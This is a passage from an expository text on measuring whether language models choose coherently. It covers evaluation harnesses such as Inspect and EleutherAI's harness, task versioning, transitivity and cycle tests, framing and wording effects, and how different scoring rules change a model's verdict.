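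A model can score in the middle of the scale because it deliberately balances efficiency and equality, fails to work out which assignment is efficient, or switches unpredictably between the two goals. The additional scores help distinguish these cases. Competency would be low if the model couldn't work out the efficient assignment, and reliability would be low if it switched between goals. In tests of models released between May 2024 and November 2025, newer ones generally scored higher on both. Most of the recent models scored high enough for Fish and colleagues to treat their trade-offs as real tendencies.

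Users can still choose a model when the parts are reported separately. If one model is at least as good as another on every part that matters to a user, it will rank at least as high under any weighting of those parts. If each model is better on some part, the user has to decide how much each part matters, whereas a published index uses weights chosen for someone else's purpose.

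## How the tests are packaged so that others can run them

People need to be able to run a test if they want to weight its parts differently or check a published score. A paper's description often leaves out details, such as how to handle a reply that names neither option. An evaluation harness is software that sends a test's prompts to a model, scores the replies and stores a log. With a shared harness, two teams can run the same code instead of each writing it from the paper. This helps with reproducibility, which means that others who rerun the test get the same result.

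### What a runnable test contains

Suppose a test involves choosing between charities. Its dataset lists the pairs of charities. A prompt template turns each pair into the text the model receives, setting the order of the options and adding the instruction to reply with one letter. A solver is the procedure for getting an answer. It can be a single prompt or a long exchange in which the model uses tools. A scorer turns the reply into a number.

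Two teams could share all of this and still get different results, so a runnable test also needs a record of the exact model, the temperature, the reasoning level and the software versions. The log stores this record with every prompt and reply. Someone who doubts a score can then read the replies and score them differently without paying for new ones.

### From command to log in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, released a free harness in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* opens with a test on short factual questions. The tester writes a short file defining a task, which is Inspect's name for a dataset, a solver and a scorer put together, and then types:

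`inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna`

Inspect then works through these steps:

1. It finds the task in the file and downloads the dataset from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models.
2. It turns each row into a sample, with the question as the input and the correct answer as the target.
3. The solver sends each input to the model and collects the reply.
4. The scorer gives the reply and the target to a grading model, which judges whether they match.
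5. Inspect summarises the scores in metrics, typically the accuracy and its standard error.
6. It saves a log, which the tester can browse with the command `inspect view`.

Options added to the command can change the result a great deal. `--limit 50` runs only 50 samples, which is useful while developing a task. `--no-score` lets the tester collect the replies first and score them later. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Task Configuration* guide, a temperature given in the command overrides the one in the task file. The file alone therefore does not show how someone ran the test, so a published score should come with its log.

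### Inspect Evals and its register

Many of the tests that Inspect runs come from a separate library, Inspect Evals. The package page for *Inspect Evals* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute as author, but Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains the library. By May 2026 it held more than 120 evaluations, some with several tasks each.

That was more than the maintainers could keep working in one package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that tests give stable results only if the versions of their supporting software stay fixed, but fixing them for every test in one package creates conflicts. Since 8 May 2026, the library has therefore accepted no code for new tests. Authors keep the code in their own public repository and submit a short file that points to one commit, a saved state of the code with a unique 40-character identifier. Users download that commit, install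 it and run it with Inspect.

When someone submits an entry to the Inspect Evals register, a program checks that the repository is public, that the commit exists and that no other test has the same name. Claude then reviews the code to look for a task with a dataset and a scorer, compare the description with what the code does, and search for security problems such as password theft. The Inspect Evals user guide lists no check that runs the whole test, and authors do not have to follow the library's guidelines on validity and scoring. Users can therefore learn from an entry where to find a test and how to start it, but the entry is weak evidence that the test measures what its title describes.

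The maintainers also tightened their policy on faults. As of the November 2026 release, they accept code changes only from contributors they have approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it, which the maintainers use to judge how serious it is and what caused it. Asking for logs is sensible because an odd score may come from the reporter's own settings. If the test is in the register, though, its authors have to correct the code in their repository, and then someone has to update the entry to the new commit. Until then, users who follow the register's instructions will keep running the faulty version.

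### Versions of tasks and datasets

Every task in the library has a version such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* explains that the number goes up when a change could make results incomparable, such as a new prompt, a different scoring rule or an edited dataset. The letter changes when old commands might stop working, for example because a setting was renamed.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, to show how changes to a test can distort comparisons between models. Version 4-B, from February 2026, raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. In the guide's made-up scores, GPT-4o gets 0.909 on version 3 and GPT-5 gets 0.955 on version 4, but some or all of the gain could come from the extra time. A tester can check by rerunning GPT-4o on the new version or running GPT-5 on the old one. Either way,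 the gap in the guide's example shrinks from 0.046 to between 0.03 and 0.035, less than the standard error of either score.

The library has its own version number, 0.30.0 in late November 2026, which follows different rules from the task versions. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats a corrected scorer as a patch, the smallest kind of library update, even though the correction can make a task's results incomparable with earlier ones. The task version, which Inspect records in the log, is therefore the one to check when comparing two scores.

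Two results from the same task version may still not be comparable, because the testers may have used different temperatures or the provider may have changed the model behind the same name. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* states that such results are comparable, but a matching version can only show that the test itself was the same.

Datasets are another weak point, because pinning the commit does not necessarily fix the data that the code downloads. Inspect's introductory example names a dataset on Hugging Face without specifying a revision. If the dataset's owner corrected some answers, the same file and command would run a different test. *About the Register* tells authors to pin external assets, but the checks in the user guide do not include this. Pinning is particularly important for consistency tests, because editing one question can break its logical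 relation to several others.

### EleutherAI's harness and SCORE

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains another widely used harness, the LM Evaluation Harness. It covers more than 60 benchmarks, and testers define most tasks in configuration files instead of writing a program. Its pipeline resembles Inspect's, but where Inspect averages the results of repeated questions by default, the LM Evaluation Harness, according to its *Scoring & Metrics* guide, uses only the first result unless the tester chooses another rule. A tester who asks each question ten times without changing this default pays for nine answers that go unused.

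EleutherAI's harness includes a consistency test, *SCORE* (2025), which checks whether a model's answers to exam questions stay the same when the prompt, the order of the options or the random seed changes. NVIDIA's *SCORE* documentation (2024) specifies ten prompts and five seeds, and defines a consistency rate based on how often pairs of answers to the same question agree. If a model answers B with seven of the prompts and C with the other three, 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53 percent.

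SCORE shows that a shared harness can score a group of answers together. But a high rate does not show coherence, since a model with a stable preference cycle could score 100 percent if someone applied the same measure to its choices.

### Which rationality tests are available

Few tests of rational choice are available in this form. In June 2026 the catalogue in the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* listed no test of transitivity, of budget choices or of whether probabilities are consistent with each other, and it did not include STEER, DTBench or ACCoRD. The nearest entry was MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs when pressured to lie. The catalogue also had GDPval, the occupational tasks that Wang and colleagues had models choose between, but that version measures how well a model does the tasks, not which ones it prefers.

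Zhou and colleagues published "Rationality Check!" with a toolkit that sends the same prompts to several models, processes the replies and draws charts comparing the models with people. The toolkit makes their benchmark easier to rerun, but it is one paper's code and isn't part of a shared harness. To repeat a result from the other tests missing from the catalogue, people have to start from whatever the researchers released or rebuild the test from the paper.

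Separate code makes it harder to compare results across papers, because each team decides how to read a badly formatted reply and whether to ask again after an error. When two papers report different cycle rates for the same model, the difference may come from these decisions. The register has made sharing easier, since researchers no longer need to fit their code into the main library. They still have to write the test as an Inspect task, which takes some care for a consistency test.

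### Sixty calls for one triple

Evaluation harnesses were built around tests with an answer key, where the software can mark each reply separately and average the marks. Coherence can only be judged by comparing several replies. Answers are intransitive, for example, when they rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The smallest useful test of transitivity has three options, which form three pairs (A and B, B and C, A and C). Showing each pair in both orders gives six prompts, and running each prompt ten times takes 60 calls to the model.

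Each prompt needs labels for its triple, its pair and its order so that the software can combine the replies that belong together. The scorer also has to convert the letter in each reply back into the option it stood for, because the option listed first is A in one prompt and B in the other.

Suppose the scorer gives a reply 1 point if it agrees with the circle A over B, B over C, C over A, and 0 if it goes the other way. Two models might then produce these results:

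| Choice | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| B over C | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| C over A | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Average score | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Model 1 ranks A above B above C every time. Model 2's majority choices form a cycle. A harness that averages all 60 scores reports 0.67 for both. (With only 20 answers per pair, Model 2's cycle could easily be due to chance, but the average would hide it just as well with 20,000.)

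The check for a cycle has to run after all 60 replies have arrived. In Inspect, the tester can write it as a custom metric. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* guide, metrics normally receive one combined score per prompt, but a metric can be set to receive the unreduced scores, in this case all 60. The metric can then count the 20 choices for each pair, find each majority and check whether the majorities form a cycle.

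Some of Inspect's defaults can cause trouble. When Inspect combines repeats, it keeps only the extra information attached to the first one, so a tester who stored the model's choice there instead of in the score would lose nine of every ten choices. Inspect can also apply a metric separately to each group of samples that share a label, such as all the prompts for one triple, but by default it calculates the overall figure by running the metric on all the samples together. This works for accuracy, but a cycle metric would be run on a mix of unrelated options, so the tester has to ask for the average of the groups.

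### Runs that stop early and samples that split groups

Running only half of a consistency test can make a model look far more coherent than it is. With an ordinary exam, a random half of the questions still gives a fair, though less precise, estimate of the model's accuracy.

Suppose the run in the example ends after the four prompts that compare A with B and B with C. The model has answered 40 questions, but no cycle is possible without the third pair. A scorer that only counts cycles will report zero, as it would for a perfectly transitive model. The option `--limit 4` has the same effect if the prompts are in this order.

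Running only a random sample of the prompts can make the reported cycle rate far too low. Suppose a dataset has 100 separate triples, with six prompts each, and a tester saves money by drawing 300 of the 600 prompts at random. Each triple has about a one in 64 chance of keeping all six prompts, so typically only one or two triples will be complete. If the true cycle rate is 20 percent and the scorer counts incomplete triples as having no cycle, the reported rate will be about 0.3 percent. Leaving out questions also biases Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit downwards.

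The remedy is to sample whole triples. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness lets the tester list exactly which items to run, as its *Entry Points* reference shows. In Inspect, the tester can instead make each triple a single sample, with a custom solver that runs all 60 calls in separate conversations. A limit of 50 then means 50 complete triples, and the ordinary average of the scores is the cycle rate. But one failed call can spoil the other 59.

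Missing replies can also change the result of a run that finishes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* converts a missing answer, such as a refusal, to 0 when it averages repeats. This is reasonable for a factual question, but in a preference test 0 may mean that the model chose the other option. For example, if A is scored as 1 and B as 0, a model that picks A eight times and refuses twelve times averages 0.4, so it appears to prefer B even though it never chose it.

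Marking the refusals as unscored causes the opposite problem, because Inspect leaves them out of the average and the model appears to choose A 100 percent of the time. The summary may also show no missing results, because it counts prompts after combining their repeats, and a prompt with a single usable reply counts as scored. The individual refusals remain in the log. A better scorer would record each reply as "A", "B" or "refused" and report all three totals for every pair.

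Inspect stops a run at the first technical error by default, so such errors are less likely to go unnoticed. Testers often relax this setting for long runs, because a brief network failure could otherwise end them. A consistency scorer should then check that every group is complete and return no result for incomplete groups.

### Open and restricted questions

Publishing a test's questions lets outsiders find its weaknesses, as with Tak and colleagues' independence test. But public questions can also end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. LiveBench, another entry in the Inspect catalogue, regularly releases new questions to address this, so scores from different periods may be based on different questions.

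Keeping questions private reduces leakage, but outsiders then have to trust the owner's answer key and scorer. It also conflicts with publishing logs, which contain the prompts. When the tester sends a private test to a company's model, the company still receives every question.

Consistency tests can avoid much of this conflict because they have no answer key to memorise and a program can often generate fresh questions. In a budget test, for example, researchers can publish the code and draw new prices for each run, then release the random seed so that others can recreate the exact questions. A developer could still train a model to satisfy the rule that a public test checks, which might not make the model more consistent in other ways.

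Fresh questions are harder to produce when the relations between them need human judgement. For example, people checked ACCoRD's constraints by hand, so changing a random seed can't produce replacements. Test creators might then publish some groups of related questions for inspection and keep the rest private. They would need to keep each group together, so that no private question has a counterpart in the public part.

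### Scores that appear in more than one place

Many people see a benchmark score on a leaderboard and never look at the test. Epoch AI republishes DTBench results from the public leaderboard of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Republishing makes scores easier to find and compare, but the same figure on two sites is still a single measurement. If the original run had a faulty scorer or lost some replies, the copy has the same error, and may still have it after the original is corrected.

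A copied score can lose the details needed to interpret it, such as the task version, the reasoning level and the number of missing replies. The Inspect Evals register partly addresses this by letting authors submit results along with a test. The entry records which commit produced the results, since it may be older than the one that users now download. But the register's checks do not include rerunning the test, so these scores also depend on the original run. Rerunning even a small part of a test, in complete groups, would give readers independent evidence that a score is right.

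## How wording and context change the result

A shared harness lets two teams send a model exactly the same prompt, but their result may not hold if the prompt is reworded. Whether a change in the model's answer is irrational depends on whether the two prompts mean the same thing.

Invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should get equivalent answers. Expected utility theory assumes it, because the theory's axioms concern outcomes and probabilities, not their wording. If an equivalent rewording reverses a model's strict preference between two lotteries, no utility function over outcomes fits both answers.

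### When two prompts ask the same thing

The clearest violations of invariance occur when only the labels change. If a tester renames options A and B as 1 and 2, the prompt contains no new information about either, so the model should choose the same option whatever its preferences. Position bias, where the choice depends on the order of the options, is the same kind of violation.

The effect of restating a gain as a loss is less clear. In a 1981 problem, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second version describes the same outcomes as deaths, so the first programme lets 400 people die for certain. People tend to choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

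The "200 are saved" and "400 die" versions are equivalent only if both numbers are exact. A reader who takes them to mean at least 200 saved and at least 400 dead sees a better sure option in the first version. A tester can prevent this by giving both numbers in each version. Wording can also be a hint. A doctor who says that 20 percent of patients die in an operation, rather than that 80 percent survive, may be advising against it.

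An added remark can give a model relevant information. Suppose a user asks for a forecast and adds, "I'm feeling optimistic about this stock." If the user knows the company, the remark is evidence, and a model could reasonably raise its probability of a rise from 50 to 60 percent. Invariance doesn't apply here, because the prompts with and without the remark contain different information.

A model's forecasts are coherent only if the probabilities of a rise and of no rise add up to 100 percent. This holds when both prompts include the same optimistic remark from the user, however informative that remark is. The loss of coherence that added notes caused in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment therefore counts against the model, even if some of those notes were informative.

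Whether two prompts pose the same choice can depend on what the chooser cares about. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), open models divided a sum between themselves and another party. Most split it nearly evenly, but they kept more when the task was presented as a currency exchange, which masked its social side. The two tasks are equivalent for a chooser that cares only about its own payoff, but the currency version hides the reason to share from one that cares about the other party. Calling the shift inconsistent therefore assumes something about the model's values.

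### Gains and losses in current models

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used four scenarios like the disease problem. Their original set always described an outbreak and a reserve fund as gains, and a storm and a wildfire as losses, so a difference between the gain and loss results could have come from the topics. They therefore wrote a second version of each scenario with the opposite wording.

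When answering without a reasoning step, all six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84 percent of the time under gain wording and 5 percent under loss wording.

The researchers also let the models read up to four cards about the options, on topics such as cost and side effects. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. GPT-4.1's fall is not strong evidence of consistency, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. The model already chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so any shift towards that option could only narrow its gap.

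Reasoning models can be sensitive to framing when they give advice, although Ge and colleagues found them insensitive to it in simple gambles. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. They gave the probability either of success or of not succeeding, and asked seven models to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4 percent of matched cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, changed its recommendation in 32.6 percent. Like Payne's stories, these scenarios look less like arithmetic than the gambles do, which may explain the difference.

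Answers switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. A patient could still act differently after a "no" than after an "uncertain" answer.

### Measurement error or the violation itself

A tester who wants to know how cautious a model is in general should treat variation between wordings as measurement error and try to remove it. If the aim is to find out whether two patients with the same odds will get the same advice, the tester should include that variation in the results.

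To test coherence, Andrews suggests writing a formal problem first, describing it in several ways and testing all the answers together, so that contradictions between paraphrases count. He would still keep the model's role fixed.

An experiment can measure the effect of one difference in wording while treating others as error. Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased each original scenario twice without changing its gain or loss wording, to see how much their results depended on particular sentences. A framing effect should also exceed the variation between repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues checked this with three models by running each prompt three times. Answers differed much more often between gain and loss versions than between repeats of the same version, so random variation alone cannot explain the effect.

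### The budget tasks in other formats

In budget tests, the way a model is asked to choose can change its consistency score. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores changed with how the prompt described the choice. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues later repeated two of these tests, one about risk and one about sharing with a stranger, and systematically varied the prompt.

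In the baseline, each of four models made 25 decisions one at a time in a single conversation, writing its own division of 100 points for each. One variation put all 25 decisions into a single prompt. Another replaced the free answer with 21 options in steps of five points. The researchers ran each condition 100 times. The table gives the average CCEI, where 1 is the best score.

| Model and task | Baseline | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
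|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The multiple-choice format hardly affected the two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but considerably lowered the scores of the two smaller ones. Rounding to the nearest five points can't explain the drop, since the larger models remained almost perfectly consistent when given the same options.

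The drop with a single prompt seems to conflict with Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, where forecasts became almost coherent when all 14 questions were asked together instead of in separate sessions, but the two experiments had different baselines. In Wang and colleagues' baseline, the model could already see its earlier decisions, so the single prompt gave it no new way to make its answers agree and only required more decisions in one reply. For the same reason, the baseline scores are weak evidence of whether a model would choose consistently across separate conversations.

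Wang and colleagues recommend asking one question at a time, with free answers, partly because human experiments work in a similar way. That is sensible for comparing models with people, but the small models also looked most consistent under these conditions, so a developer who plans to use one of them with multiple-choice menus should test it with menus. Of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, nine used both free and multiple-choice answers, two used only free answers and one used only multiple choice.

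### Assigned roles

Wang and colleagues also gave the models 14 personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None significantly changed the consistency of any model's budget choices. In a second set of tasks, including games about sharing and contributing to a common fund, personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 35.7 percent of comparisons.

These results are compatible because GARP requires only that some utility function fit the choices. A model can choose differently when playing a cautious accountant than when playing a generous nurse, yet be consistent within each role.

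In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) reports a much larger effect of roles. He set up assistants based on OpenAI's o1-mini as a basic agent, a biotechnology expert and an economist, and gave each one 100 sets of 25 budget decisions. The average CCEI was 0.916 for the basic agent, 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialisation makes economic choices less rational.

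Wen lists 99 GARP violations for the basic agent and 88 for the biotechnology expert, so the expert did better by that count. If these are counts of failed sets out of 100, the expert's other 12 sets must each have had a CCEI of 1. The 88 failed sets would then have averaged less than 0.01, which looks more like a mistake in recording the purchases or computing the index than extreme inconsistency.

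The comparison with GPT has a similar problem. Wen attributes an average CCEI of 0.873 and three violations to Chen and colleagues' experiment, but three failures in 100 sets could not lower the average below 0.97, and Chen and colleagues reported averages above 0.997. Wang and colleagues found no effect using four models and far more personas, which is better evidence, although o1-mini could still respond differently.

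Other experiments with roles have found modest effects. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), twelve models were about four percentage points more likely to answer questions from prospect theory rationally when told to act as rational investors. A role can also change what the prompt asks. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), GPT-4's choices shifted differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one. Both shifts could be reasonable, since good advice for a teenager may differ from what a teenager would do.

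### Answer scales and the option to stay neutral

*Randomness, Not Representation* tested five models on 180 survey questions about values. The researchers reversed the order of the answer scale, or had the model reply with a number instead of the words beside it. Neither change alters the meaning of any answer, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the average answers of people in different countries. If two models were tested with different answer formats, the effect of the format could therefore look like a cultural difference between them.

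They also had models compare cover letters written in different cultural styles. Requiring an explanation before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. These are weaker cases of inconsistency because an explanation gives a model more text to work from, and a hiring manager may want different things from a letter than an applicant does.

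The retest of Mazeika and colleagues' country comparisons is the hardest result to interpret. GPT-4o ranked lives by country only when it had no neutral option, and otherwise chose "no preference" for every pair. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o values the lives equally when it is allowed to answer that way. It may instead have a slight preference but choose the neutral answer whenever one is available, because training has made that the acceptable reply to such a question. As with position bias, a small difference in value would help distinguish these explanations. If the neutral option saved nine people and either country's option saved ten, a model that valued the lives equally should stop choosing neutral.

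### How to read a span of 74.7 points

The largest recent figure for wording effects comes from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on problems with correct answers. It used 500 problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). One language model reworded the problems, another discarded rewordings that changed the answer, and a third marked the replies. About 20 rewordings per problem remained. Eight open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, then answered every version once at a temperature of zero.

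The researchers computed two scores besides the usual one. The best-case score counts a problem as correct if the model solves at least one version of it. The worst-case score counts a problem as correct only if the model solves every version. The difference between them, called the span, averaged 74.7 percentage points over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, Phi-4's usual score on GSM8K was 93.4 percent, its worst-case score was 38.2 percent and its best-case score was 99.2 percent.

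This range shows the extremes. A different rewording may have caused Phi-4 to fail on each problem it missed, so its 38.2 percent is not its score on any single style of rewording. Suppose a model solves every problem as originally worded, and each rewording independently has a 5 percent chance of making it fail. It would score 95 percent on a randomly chosen rewording, but with 20 rewordings per problem, its worst-case score would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent.

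The span also grows with the number of rewordings. In the same example, five rewordings would give a worst-case score of 77 percent. In the real data, one rewording revealed 30 percent of the problems on which a model's correctness eventually changed, five revealed 74 percent, and ten revealed 93 percent. Spans are therefore comparable only if the testers used similar numbers and kinds of rewordings.

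The results for individual kinds of rewording come closer to what a typical user would experience. Across all models and benchmarks, adding whitespace turned 11.7 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9 percent. Some rewordings also corrected wrong answers. The average score over all rewordings would show the net effect, but the main results include only the original, best-case and worst-case scores.

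Some rewordings may not have been equivalent. In one original problem, the third of four books is 5 mm thinner than the second. In the abridged example of its reworded version, the question is how much thinner the third book is. Phi-4's answer was that there was insufficient information, which would be correct if the full version never gave the 5 mm figure. No person checked the rewordings or the marking, as Thakur and colleagues acknowledge. When they used other models to reword and mark the problems, the share of problems that a model solved as originally worded but failed in some other version fell from 45.9 percent to between 34 and 36 percent. The ranking of models by fragility barely changed, so it is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

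Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lose many more correct answers than they gain. Much of that imbalance is expected, since a model that already solves 95 percent of the problems can gain at most 5 points. On GSM8K, the strongest model, GPT-OSS-20B, failed at least one version of 60 percent of the problems it had originally solved, compared with 94 percent for Mistral-7B, one of the weakest. By that measure, the stronger model was less sensitive to wording. None of the eight models was close to the leading models of late 2026, so the 74.7-point figure should not be applied to them.

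### Reporting results over many wordings

The usual remedy is to write many equivalent prompts, run them all and report the spread as well as the average. More repeats of one prompt are no substitute. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model chooses option A across all reasonable wordings. If the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of *σ<sub>w</sub>*, and single replies to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of *σ<sub>r</sub>*, then *K* randomly chosen wordings with *n* replies each give an average whose standard error is

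√(*σ<sub>w</sub>*²/*K* + *σ<sub>r</sub>*²/(*Kn*)).

Suppose the standard deviation between wordings, *σ<sub>w</sub>*, is 10 percentage points, and the standard deviation between replies to the same wording, *σ<sub>r</sub>*, is about 49, which is typical when a model chooses each option about half the time. A hundred replies to one wording give a standard error of about 11 points, and spreading the hundred replies over 20 wordings reduces it to about 5. With one wording, the standard error stays above 10 points however many replies the tester collects.

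The formula assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of those people use. Twenty paraphrases from one language model may resemble each other more than questions from twenty users would. A useful report would explain where the wordings came from and give the results for each one, so readers can see whether a few unusual prompts cause most of the spread.

The order of the calculations also matters in a coherence test. Suppose one wording yields 70 percent for rain and 40 percent for no rain, and another yields 50 and 40. Each pair is incoherent, but averaging the probabilities first would hide both errors, because the averages, 60 and 40, add up to 100. If the tester instead computes the arbitrage profit for each wording and then averages the profits, the result is 0.05. Pooling all the answers, as Andrews proposes, also catches the disagreement between the two probabilities of rain.

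A user who sees only one reply can't tell how a model's answers vary, and an average may not show it either. Suppose two models each recommend a treatment 70 percent of the time. The first does so at random whatever the wording, while the second always recommends it for seven of ten wordings and never for the other three. Asking again might reveal the first model's uncertainty, but a user of the second model whose phrasing is one of those three will never get the recommendation by repeating the question. If anxious patients tend to describe their odds as a chance of failure, they could systematically get different advice from other patients with identical odds.

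Reducing the variation between wordings helps users more than reporting an average across them. When Zhang and colleagues restated the probability in one standard form before the model answered, the rate at which its recommendations changed between gain and loss wording fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent. This works only where software can recognise that two descriptions are equivalent. The standard form also determines which recommendation everyone gets, so someone still has to check that the recommendation is good.

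## How scoring rules change the result

After choosing the wordings and collecting the replies, a tester still needs a rule for judging the model from them. Two reasonable rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Thirty replies and six verdicts

Suppose a tester asks a model about three pairs of options, ten times each. The model picks A over B six times, B over C six times, and C over A six times.

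| Scoring rule | Verdict | Question the rule answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the ten replies | Cycle, a violation rate of 100% | Do the model's most common choices fit one ranking? |
| One reply drawn per pair | Cycle 28% of the time, against 25% for coin flips | How often would a person who asks each question once get circular answers? |
| Fewer than 7 in 10 counts as indifference | No violation | Do any clear preferences contradict each other? |
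| At least 9 in 10 required on every pair | Violation | Does the model follow one ranking nearly every time? |
| Mixture of rankings | No violation, since the three rates add up to 1.8 and the limit is 2 | Could the model be switching between consistent rankings? |
| Bayes factor | Inconclusive | Are there enough replies to tell? |

The majority rule ignores the margin, so this model gets the same score as one whose thirty choices all followed the same cycle. If two of the C-over-A replies had gone the other way, the majorities would have formed a consistent ranking. If every reply were a coin flip, about 11 percent of triples would still produce a majority cycle.

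If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60 percent of the time, drawing one reply per pair gives a cycle with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28 percent. A model that ranked A above B above C and followed this ranking 60 percent of the time would produce cycles 24 percent of the time, and a model that chose at random would produce them 25 percent of the time. Scoring one reply per pair therefore hardly separates a weak cycle from a weak ranking or pure chance, but it does describe what a person who asks each question once will see.

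The Bayes factor comes from *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025). It compares how well the replies fit a rule with how well they fit a model that imposes no rule. If every choice probability is equally likely beforehand, there is a 75 percent chance that the majorities fit a ranking. The thirty replies lower this to about 60 percent, so the Bayes factor is 60/75, or 0.8. Song and colleagues treat anything between 0.316 and 3.16 as inconclusive. With a hundred replies per pair at the same rates, the factor would be about 0.09, which counts as substantial evidence of a violation.

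Researchers who use a threshold such as 7 in 10 to identify a preference must also decide how to score pairs that fall short of it. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C 60 percent of the time, and A over C 80 percent of the time. If pairs below the threshold count as indifference, the model is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C. This is a violation if indifference, like preference, has to be transitive.

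### Two studies of similar gambles

In a 2025 study, Song and colleagues had ten Llama models choose between gambles from classic experiments on people. Each set had five gambles, with the prize falling as the chance of winning rose. They collected 20 replies per pair and calculated 600 Bayes factors for the majority and mixture rules. Only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, all in models trained for chat.

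*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, tested 20 models, including those ten, on largely the same gambles. The researchers read the choice probabilities directly from the model and failed a set if any of its ten triples broke the rule. About a quarter of the sets failed the majority rule. The added models may explain part of the increase, but the scoring was also much stricter, because a 50.1 percent leaning now counted as a preference and no result could be inconclusive.

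The comparison between chat models and base models, which have not had the chat models' extra training, also depends on the rule. In the 2026 study, chat models passed the majority rule more often than base models (an average of 24.4 of 30 cases, compared with 19.9) but passed the mixture rule less often (24.9 cases, compared with 28.5). The base models' probabilities were probably closer to one half, where the mixture rule is easiest to pass and a tiny leaning either way decides whether a model passes the majority rule. Song and colleagues give a similar explanation for why raising the temperature, which pushes probabilities towards one half, raised the average number of mixture passes from 25.2 to 28.1.

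The 75 percent rule shows how much the exact definition matters. As printed, it requires only that if A beats B and B beats C at least 75 percent of the time, A also beats C at least 75 percent of the time. A model that chose by coin flip would pass, because no option would beat another that often. Yet almost no model passed, so the scoring program evidently also required a clear choice on every pair.

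### Pass-or-fail and graded violations

At the default temperature, 330 of the 6,000 triples in the 2026 study (5.5 percent) formed cycles, while about 26 percent of the sets failed. Both figures describe the same choices, but the rate for sets is higher because one cyclic triple fails the whole set.

Pass rates also depend on the number of options. With five options, 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choice fit a ranking, so random choices pass 12 percent of the time. With the seven moral principles that Wasson and colleagues used, random choices pass 0.24 percent of the time. The 60 percent pass rate for their choice sets under the majority rule is therefore harder to achieve than the 74 percent for gambles.

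A graded measure shows how large a violation is. Chawla and colleagues' shortfall is 0.2 for the worked example and 1 for a model that makes every circular choice every time. But a graded score needs a clear meaning. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the "index of intransitivity" in the neuroscience study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* had no basis in a model of choice. In their commentary, which has the same title, they reclassified the study's participants using the majority and mixture rules.

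A pass-or-fail test of probabilities needs a tolerance, since rounding alone can break a rule. Suppose a model gives each of three equally likely outcomes a probability of 0.33. The total is 0.99, so if a winning bet pays 1, someone who bets on all three outcomes at those prices is guaranteed a profit of 0.0033 per bet. If the model answers 0.3333 instead, the profit is only 0.00003 per bet. A tester who set the tolerance at 0.001 would call the first answers incoherent and the second coherent, although the model's view was the same.

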